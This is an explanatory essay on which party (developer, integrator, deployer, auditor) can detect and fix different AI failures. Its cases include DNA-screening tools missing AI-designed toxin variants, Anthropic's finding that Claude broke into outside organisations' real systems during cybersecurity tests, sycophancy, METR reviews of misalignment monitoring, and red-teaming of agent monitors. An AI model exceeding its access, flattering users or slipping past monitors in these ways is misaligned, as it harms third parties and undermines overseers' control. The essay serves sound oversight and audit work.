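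Permissions are therefore one of the few areas where a fix can be nearly complete, at least for a particular action and as long as the agent cannot find a way around the limit. But some tasks require the access, such as updating customer records. In those cases, the best available protection may be a person who approves each change, or a good backup. Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier state.

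Permissions also matter for the add-ons that other companies connect to an assistant. Google cites malicious add-ons that let attackers listen to people talking near Amazon Alexa devices and Google's own smart speakers. The company behind the assistant can limit what all add-ons may do, while a household can only remove the ones it knows about.

Deployers can usually limit an agent's access without waiting for the integrator, by giving it its own account with narrow rights instead of an employee's account. A developer can train a model to ask before it does something irreversible. This helps in every product that uses the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ask every time.

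### Wrong or outdated facts in one domain

A model's training data ends at some date and may not include a particular company's rules. When a chatbot gets recent facts or company rules wrong, the integrator and deployer are often better placed than the developer to fix the error. The integrator can have the application look up current documents, and the deployer can make sure those documents are right. If the developer retrains the model instead, the facts may have changed again before it is ready. Air Canada, for instance, was better placed than any model developer to know its own bereavement fares. The same applies to answers about where and when to vote, because local officials can change the details shortly before an election.

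Letting a language model look things up reduces its errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. An answer counted as a *hallucination* if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. Both companies had advertised their products as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations.

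These figures date from 2024, and newer models probably do better, but the causes of the errors are likely to change more slowly. A search can return the wrong case or an overturned one, and a model can misread the right one. An integrator can fix the search, but if the model keeps misreading cases, the integrator may have to ask the developer for a better one or change supplier. Meanwhile, the deployer can send questions on the risky subject to a person or an official page instead of the chatbot.

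### Unequal error rates between groups

A system can work well on average and still fail some groups much more often than others. Audits of facial-analysis software found the best-known examples. The cause is usually the training data or what the developer trained the system to predict, so the developer is the main party that can fix it.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The developer had trained the software to predict how much a patient would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen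 for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on its own national data. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the bias fell by 84%. A hospital could not have made that change, because it did not control what the software predicted. But it could have stopped treating the score as an automatic cut-off and had doctors review patients just below the line.

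Even a willing developer may be unable to remove every inequality between groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. If one group has a higher rate of the condition being predicted, a score that means the same thing for both groups will generally produce different error rates. Somebody has to choose which inequality matters most, and the developer can implement that choice, but the deployer usually knows more about how each kind of error affects people.

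### Harm best blocked outside the AI industry

Some dangers require a physical step before they can hurt anyone. Someone with an AI-designed toxin on a computer still has to obtain the DNA that encodes it, usually from a company that makes DNA to order. Many of these companies use software that compares orders with known dangerous sequences, so a toxin that works like a known one but has a different sequence might get through.

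Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *The Paraphrase Project*, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used open-source AI protein-design models to generate variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the number of variants at roughly 76,000. The researchers ran the matching DNA sequences through screening software but never made any of the proteins.

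The software recognised nearly all of the natural proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool flagged only about 23% of them, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The journal's own news story, *Made-to-order bioweapons*, likewise mentions a tool that missed more than 75%. The people involved kept the weakness secret while the screening providers prepared patches. The results look like this:

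| | Share of AI-designed variants detected |
|---|---|
| Before the patches, one weak tool | About 23% |
| After the patches, average of the tools, all variants | 72% |
| After the patches, average of the tools, variants most likely to work | 97% |

In the first two rows, 23% is the result for a single tool and 72% is an average over several, so the difference between them is not the average improvement. The 97% comes from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper. It is the most relevant number for safety because only variants that work are toxic. But it relies on computer predictions of which variants would work, and the tools still missed about 3% of those.

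The developers of the design models could have done little about this failure, because the models were open source and anyone with a copy could keep using it. The screening providers could check every order they received, whichever model the customer had used. Developers can still help with future tools, and Ticong quotes Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, in favour of building protections into them. Governments also have a role, because some DNA sellers do not screen orders at all and a software patch does not help there.

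A determined buyer might also order a gene in small pieces and assemble it later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 sequences (AI-designed variants and the natural originals) into fragments and tested four patched tools on them. Without further changes, two tools reliably detected the sequences from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the DNA code. A third missed many fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

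This is good evidence that cutting a sequence up does not hide it, but weaker evidence about variants that the tools already had trouble with, because the researchers chose only variants that at least three of the four tools had caught whole. They also found that the tools become worse at detecting fragments as the fragments become less like the natural ones. If AI models learn to design working toxins with almost no resemblance to known ones, software that looks for resemblance will stop working. Current design models seem largely unable to do this. Software that would instead predict what a sequence does is not yet ready for use.

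### Software flaws that an AI model finds

Mythos Preview raises a similar problem for computer security. It can find flaws in widely used software, which can help attackers. Anthropic can limit who uses the model, but other models will find the same flaws. The lasting remedy is to repair the code, which only its maintainers can do.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives the maintainers of important software a head start over attackers in finding flaws. Partners scan their own code with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports what it finds. One flaw found early on was in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers have patched it.

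Fixes come fastest when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. In the three weeks to 22 May, companies using another Anthropic model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because outsiders' reports usually go to volunteers, many of whom are already overloaded.

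The total has since grown, and people disagree about how to count it. Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws, of which the company had reported 5,087 to 680 projects. It counts 629 as patched. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of 217 from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

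Both numbers come from Anthropic's records. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The second figure is a better measure of how many flaws have a remedy, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported.

Maintainers have not necessarily neglected the other 88%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that do not exist. Outside security firms had confirmed as real 94.2% of the 6,376 possible flaws they reviewed, but that rate does not cover unreviewed flaws, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix.

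Anthropic's ability to check its findings also limits how many flaws get fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. A maintainer's patch protects the companies and people who use the software only after they install it, so even a maintainer who responds promptly can provide only part of the fix.

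### The eight types compared

Auditors can use the table below to decide whom to contact first, but it does not list every remedy. Many failures have several partial remedies, and a single failure can belong to more than one type. The leaking chatbot, for example, was vulnerable to prompt injection and also had too much access to personal data.

Publishing a model's weights also changes who is best placed to fix a failure, because whoever runs a copy then controls it. This works well for flattery or unequal error rates, which that person may want to fix, but badly for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants the capability has no reason to remove it. The remaining protections against dangerous capabilities are measures the developer took before publication, such as filtering the training data, and barriers outside the AI industry, such as DNA screening.

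| Type of failure | Main remedy holder | What others can do meanwhile | Complete or partial | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in the weights | Developer | Host vets customers and filters requests; integrator limits topics | Partial | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| Requests that get past refusals | Developer, or the host for filters | Integrator narrows the application and adds its own filter | Partial | Filters cut successful attempts from 86% to 4.4% |
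| Flattery and other trained habits | Developer | Integrator rewrites the system prompt or uses an older version | Complete for a bad update, partial for the habit | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days |
| Instructions planted in data | Integrator | Developer trains resistance; deployer removes sensitive data | Partial, but can rule out particular actions | CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% without protection |
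| Excessive permissions | Integrator | Deployer uses a restricted account and keeps backups | Nearly complete for a particular action | Replit separated test databases from live ones |
| Wrong or outdated facts | Integrator for the search, deployer for the documents | Deployer sends risky questions to a person; developer improves the model | Partial | Legal tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, against 43% for GPT-4 |
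| Unequal error rates | Developer | Deployer reviews cut-offs and borderline cases | Partial | A new prediction target cut the bias in hospital software by 84% |
| Harm best blocked outside the AI industry | DNA-screening providers; software maintainers | Developer restricts access and shares findings; governments require screening | Partial | Patched DNA screening caught 97% of the likeliest toxins; maintainers patched 629 of 5,087 reported software flaws |

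## What developers, integrators, deployers and auditors each find, and what they can do about it

A developer, an integrator, a deployer and an auditor testing the same chatbot would probably find different failures, because each can see a different part of the system. Each also has reasons not to look for certain failures, or not to report them.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can change at once | What it must ask of others | What it may prefer not to find or publish |
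|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, its own tests, and traffic on models it hosts | Release dates, training runs, filters on hosted models | What customers build, and what happens to their users | Failures that would delay a launch, and details that would help competitors |
| Integrator | Its own prompts, code and logs, and the model's output | Prompts, filters, tools | How the developer trained and tested the model, and a better version of it | Problems it has no staff or money to fix |
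| Deployer | Real users, and what happened to them afterwards | Alert thresholds, staff procedures, whether to use the product at all | Any change to the model or the application | Proof that it knew about a harm and carried on |
| Auditor | Whatever it can buy, or whatever a company agrees to show it | Its own tests and report | Access, and every repair | Conclusions that might cost it future access |

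The last column describes incentives, and a particular organisation may resist them.

### Developers

A developer knows more than anyone else about how a model came to behave as it does. It can compare versions, search its test records and retrain the model. It can also slow training or delay a release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. OpenAI also delayed a model release that August, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

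But a developer can hold the records of a failure for months without noticing it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

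Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search was much wider than the first, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise bad behaviour by Claude models. Anthropic had looked at its own files again because METR, an outsider, was about to see them, so METR contributed to the discovery without having to find anything itself.

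The company missed a problem with its safeguards for even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters) for chemical and biological risks went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic raised its estimate of the related risk as a result, but still rated it no higher than "low".

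Developers know least about how people use their models. A developer that hosts its model can, at least in principle, read the conversations, but a conversation may look harmless without its context. A sexually explicit exchange might be acceptable between a chatbot and an adult. FoloToy knew that its bear was talking to children, but OpenAI might not have been able to tell from the text. The developer also rarely learns what happened next, such as whether a patient followed the model's medical advice and got worse.

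Finding a failure before a launch may delay the launch, so developers have a reason to choose tests they expect their models to pass. OpenAI's launch tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, though there is no evidence that the company avoided the subject on purpose. Developers also have a reason to look hard, since a failure usually harms them more when somebody else finds it first. Anthropic itself published both the missed transcripts and the classifier gap.

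### Integrators

The best evidence on integrators comes from *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its "downstream developers" build software around existing models, so most of them count as integrators here. The researchers interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each and surveyed 86. They also took 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and sorted them by type of failure.

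Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their products for safety in some way. The quality of the testing varied a great deal. One interviewee's team picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. Only five interviewees described checking information about the underlying model for safety problems, and only three described examining the data used to train or fine-tune it. Eight said they relied on the companies they dealt with to follow safe practices.

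The survey asked how often respondents did about ten of these practices, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (as a critical priority). Ensuring data quality scored highest, at 3.25. Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and about 13% of respondents never did it. This is a pity, because users see failures that no tester anticipated, and the integrator is often the only company they can complain to.

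Integrators may also be testing for the wrong things. In Gao and colleagues' survey, irresponsible or unintended use of the software, including relying on it too much, got the lowest importance score of eight concerns (though still 4.21 out of 5). Such use played a part in 30.9% of the incidents in the database. Respondents also tested less often for misuse than for bad model behaviour. The comparison between the survey and the incidents is loose, because the database covers systems such as self-driving cars and the people in the study did not build the systems that failed. The results still suggest that integrators pay more attention to the model's output than to how people might use it.

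When an integrator finds a failure, it may be unable to tell whether the model already had it. Respondents rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as their two biggest difficulties, both at 4.26 out of 5. Gao and colleagues use "poor documentation" to mean incomplete or missing safety test results for models and datasets. One interviewee added that the published tests often don't match the field the product is for. Another described a team that first checked for mistakes in its own fine-tuning, which was sensible because that was the part it could inspect.

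An integrator has to ask the developer what the training data contained, which tests the model passed and failed, and what changed in each new version. Gao and colleagues recommend that developers publish all of this and keep it up to date.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and interviewed 13 of them. The other five interviewees were personal contacts. In the survey, 47% of respondents had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. All participants described their own habits, which people tend to do generously. The interviewees may also have had unusually good access to the models, because many on Hugging Face come with weights that anyone can download. An integrator that rents a closed model probably knows less about it.

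Money affects what integrators look for. In the survey, 74% agreed that a lack of money and time made safety work harder, and an interviewee from a small company said the company had no big budget for it. A disclaimer is much cheaper than a repair, and one interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

### Deployers

Deployers know how things turned out, which the other evaluators usually don't. The standard example, which predates today's chatbots, is a model that the American company Epic Systems included in its hospital record software. Hundreds of hospitals used it to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's predictions with what happened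 in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

The main measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

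| At the hospital's alert threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 7% |
| Stays that set off an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 67% |
| Alerts that were followed by sepsis | 12% |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and the alert would still have missed two thirds of the cases.

The hospital could move the threshold on its own, either lowering it to catch more cases or raising it to reduce false alarms, with each change worsening the other result. But moving the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, because the model still ranks the patients in the same order. Improving the ranking required changing the model, which belonged to Epic.

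Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reported the following year that the company had revised the model. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins and some of the data the model used. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before relying on it. So the finding did reach the party that could act on it, though more than a year passed. Part of the remedy fell to the hospitals, and small ones may not have anyone who can do that work.

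The Michigan study was possible because a university hospital, unlike a bank or a shop, employs researchers who gain from publishing a result like this.

Singapore has tried to help deployers with testing. In February 2025 the government-owned AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation. TechNode Global counts ten industries among them, including finance and healthcare.

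AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out rules for the pilot that differ from those of most AI safety evaluations. The application had to be live or on its way to going live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it. The Foundation gives two reasons for testing the whole application. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can, so a general test of the model doesn't show whether the product is good enough. The application also connects the model to databases and older software, which can fail too.

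EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. That makes sense when what counts as a failure depends on the business, but it also makes testing expensive. The 17 organisations were willing to let outsiders in, so they are presumably more careful than most. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a free starter kit that should help others. It covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks on the system.

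Pairing a deployer with a testing firm also makes it easier to find someone who can act on a fault, because the deployer is present when the firm finds it and can change its own procedures or documents straight away. If the fault is in the model, though, both have to write to the developer like any other outsider.

### Auditors, and why access matters

An auditor that sees only a system's outputs can usually describe a symptom. To name a cause, it normally needs to see more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the general case that auditors need a model's inner workings and its documentation as well as its answers. The kinds of access differ roughly as follows:

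| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the system fails, how often, and on which requests | Which component is at fault |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions, and which safeguards it says it has | Whether the documents leave something out |
| Logs | What happened in real use, and often which settings were in force | Why the model responded as it did |
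| Weights and the ability to retrain | Whether changing the model removes the failure | How the failure plays out in products the auditor hasn't seen |

METR's work on Anthropic's models covers several of these levels. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API. The model solved some that no public model had solved, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its capabilities from these tests. METR also saw it choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. This observation is useful, but Anthropic can't tell from it what to change in training.

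In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could also read the model's written reasoning, over ten business days. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. Written reasoning can show the step where a model went wrong, if it accurately records what the model did. But most of the evidence in this assessment came from Anthropic itself, which could also edit METR's summary before both sides agreed on the text.

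Documents can reveal the cause of a problem when the fault is in the developer's own methods. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons from outside Anthropic's report. Anthropic could correct the count in minutes, and only Anthropic could run a better survey of its staff.

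#### METR's review of October 2026

A later METR review dealt with the harder question of the risk of catastrophe from *misaligned* models, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, made in its August 2026 risk report, that this risk was low. They worked solely from the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public one. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

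Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. The examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

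Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. METR's agreement seems to rest mostly on the claim about abilities. That claim is the most likely to fail as models improve, so Anthropic will need better evidence for the others.

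Only Anthropic can answer the main criticisms:

- **Would its tests notice a misaligned model?** One way to find out is to train a model to be misaligned on purpose and see whether the tests catch it, which requires control of the training. Anthropic already cites its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", but METR was not convinced. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, when its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was.
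- **How much does its monitoring miss?** To measure this, somebody has to go through the logs of what the models did inside the company, or plant bad behaviour there and count how much of it the monitors flag.

More access would therefore have helped, but Cotra doubts that it would be enough. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step toward such claims, but in several of them Anthropic says only that something is "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to say what evidence would prove that wrong.

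#### What auditors can publish

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far deeper access for this study, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

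METR could still publish its overall conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

An auditor with deeper access may learn more but be able to publish less of the evidence. This matters less for getting a fault fixed than it seems, because the developer already has the redacted evidence. But everyone else, including integrators and regulators, has to take METR's word for conclusions they cannot check, and cannot use the missing evidence to protect themselves.

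There is also a dispute about whether METR is independent enough to be trusted. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away, and has personal ties to Anthropic that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them.

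The point about power is hard to answer, since Anthropic decides what METR sees. The evidence that this has softened METR's conclusions is weaker. METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its reviews, and did so in the October review while Anthropic held a veto. But in all of these reviews METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, and nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that the risk was high.

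Outside reviewers can still get results. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in how OpenAI watched its own AI agents. The company then extended its monitoring, although some changes were already under way.

### A duty on the wrong party: New York's Local Law 144

Lawmakers can widen the gap between finding and fixing problems if they make an organisation without the necessary access responsible for testing. New York City did this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that plays a large part in selecting job applicants, or employees for promotion. An employer that uses such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises.

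The employer is a deployer, and it usually bought the tool from a vendor that has the model and often the data an auditor would need. A single employer may also have too few applicants for a meaningful comparison between groups. The city's rules therefore let employers rely on an audit that pools data from several of them, but normally only the vendor can pool it.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They also found that, after industry lobbying, the definition of a covered tool had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

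Two counts give an idea of how little the law has produced:

| Who counted | Employers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance* | 391 | 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates |
| New York State Comptroller (December 2025) | 32 | The Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations, and the city agency had found one |

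The first count doesn't mean that more than 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer has nothing to post if it uses no such tool or has decided that its tool plays only a small part in the decision. Outsiders can't tell these employers apart from those that broke the law, which is why Wright and colleagues chose their title.

*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports the Comptroller's figures, which come from a much smaller sample but suggest that the agency was missing problems another reviewer could find in the same companies. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

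Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily fairer tools. The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to post a bad result and keep using the tool. The employer can stop using the tool or give it less weight, but only the vendor can retrain it. Posting unequal results may also give evidence to rejected applicants' lawyers, so employers have a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

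A more workable law would split the duty. The vendor would have to pay for the audit, supply the data and correct the model. The employer would have to check that an audit exists, tell candidates about the tool, and stop using it if the results are bad enough. Employers would still need to check their own figures occasionally, because a tool that treats groups equally across all of a vendor's customers may not do so among the applicants for one job.

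## Choosing which version of the system to test

Chatbots and agents, like hiring tools, can do well in one setting and badly in another, because the model's behavior depends on the filters, instructions and software around it. The version of the system a tester chooses to test largely determines who can act on the result.

### Four things to test

The four main targets run from the model alone to the product in people's hands.

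| Target | Question it answers | Who can use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | What could the model do if its protections failed or somebody removed them? | The developer, when deciding whether to release the model and how closely to guard the weights; governments |
| The hosted model with safeguards | What does a company get when it rents the model? | The developer and host; integrators choosing a model |
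| The finished application | What does the product do as sold? | The integrator; deployers deciding whether to buy it |
| The application in real use | What do people do with it, and what happens to them? | The deployer; the integrator and developer, if somebody tells them |

PIRG tested FoloToy's Kumma bear as a finished application. Testing the hosted model would have meant holding the same long conversations with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and the results would have been more useful to OpenAI than to parents. A test of real use would have looked at how long children talk to the bear. If most of them lose interest after five minutes, the failures PIRG found in much longer conversations may be rare.

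The model without safeguards is the hardest of the four versions for an outsider to test, because its trained refusals remain in the weights even after the filters are switched off. The developer can make a version that refuses very little, but outsiders can do so only if the weights are public.

Companies also hold most of the data on real use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations in the Claude app were specifically about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A test made up of requests for voting advice would therefore have covered something people rarely do. But these counts don't show whether Claude's answers were right or caused anyone to miss a deadline.

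### The API and the public chatbot

Researchers usually test models through an API, because a program can send thousands of requests that way. The public chatbot adds a hidden system prompt and often other layers, such as filters, memory and web search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). They sent identical prompts to the API and chatbot versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems within seconds of each other, with memory and (where possible) web search turned off.

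Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), all seven systems scored lower in the chatbot than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Some gaps were much larger, and some were reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chatbot on a test of sycophancy, while GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in ChatGPT (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%) on a test of social bias.

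Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot by adding system prompts that people had published online. For the five systems with such prompts, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the other available settings didn't reliably close it either. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Part of the gap could also come from a difference in the models, since the companies don't reveal which model version the chatbot uses. The cause matters little to an auditor, because either way the API score measures something other than what the public uses.

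The gap also appears in long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT did worse than the API.

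Each version had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if the direction of the difference can change from one model to the next, an auditor can't correct an API result by a standard amount. Kumma, for example, ran on GPT-4o through the API. A reassuring test of ChatGPT would have been weak evidence about the bear, because whatever made ChatGPT safer may not have been included in the API.

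Results can also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. This is one reason a report should give the date and exact version of the system the auditor tested.

### How the harness changes safety scores

An agent also needs a *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, context, permissions and stopping rules. Researchers often call it a scaffold. A *configuration* is the exact combination of model version, prompts, safeguards, harness and settings in a test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much safety scores change with the harness, using six models available in February 2026. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

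- **Direct:** the model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model can reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, separate calls ("workers") deal with the parts, and a final call combines their work.

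The questions came from published benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Across 60,112 scored answers, direct calls did best, with 75.9% counted as safe. ReAct (75.1%) and multi-agent (75.0%) were close behind, but map-reduce reached only 68.6%. The 7.3-point drop from direct calls to map-reduce is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, although "unsafe" here includes getting a truthfulness question wrong.

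These averages hide large differences between models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points overall, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.8. On the sycophancy questions, Opus did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, but the average across all models hardly changed. An integrator who saw only that average would wrongly conclude that map-reduce had no effect on sycophancy in Opus or Llama.

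#### How much comes from the question format

Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. When map-reduce split up a question, the workers usually didn't receive the answer options, though the final call did. Gringras therefore ran a separate experiment in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. For comparison, two of the question sets tested knowledge instead of safety.

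| Questions about | Score, multiple choice | Score, open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (knowledge) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

(Differences may not match exactly because of rounding.)

On the safety questions, changing the format moved the score by about 5 to 20 points, while the worst harness moved the overall average by 7.3. The formats were also scored differently, since software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key and a language model judged the open-ended ones. So the table shows that two reasonable ways of testing the same thing can give quite different numbers, but not that models behave more safely when they can write freely.

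Question format can't fully explain map-reduce's effect on scores, because open-ended questions raised the scores for truthfulness and bias, while map-reduce lowered both. I think the most likely explanation is that the final call has to match the workers' answers to options the workers never saw.

Real users rarely send multiple-choice questions, so a product might not have this problem. But a harness that splits up tasks could lose other text, such as a note that the user is a child.

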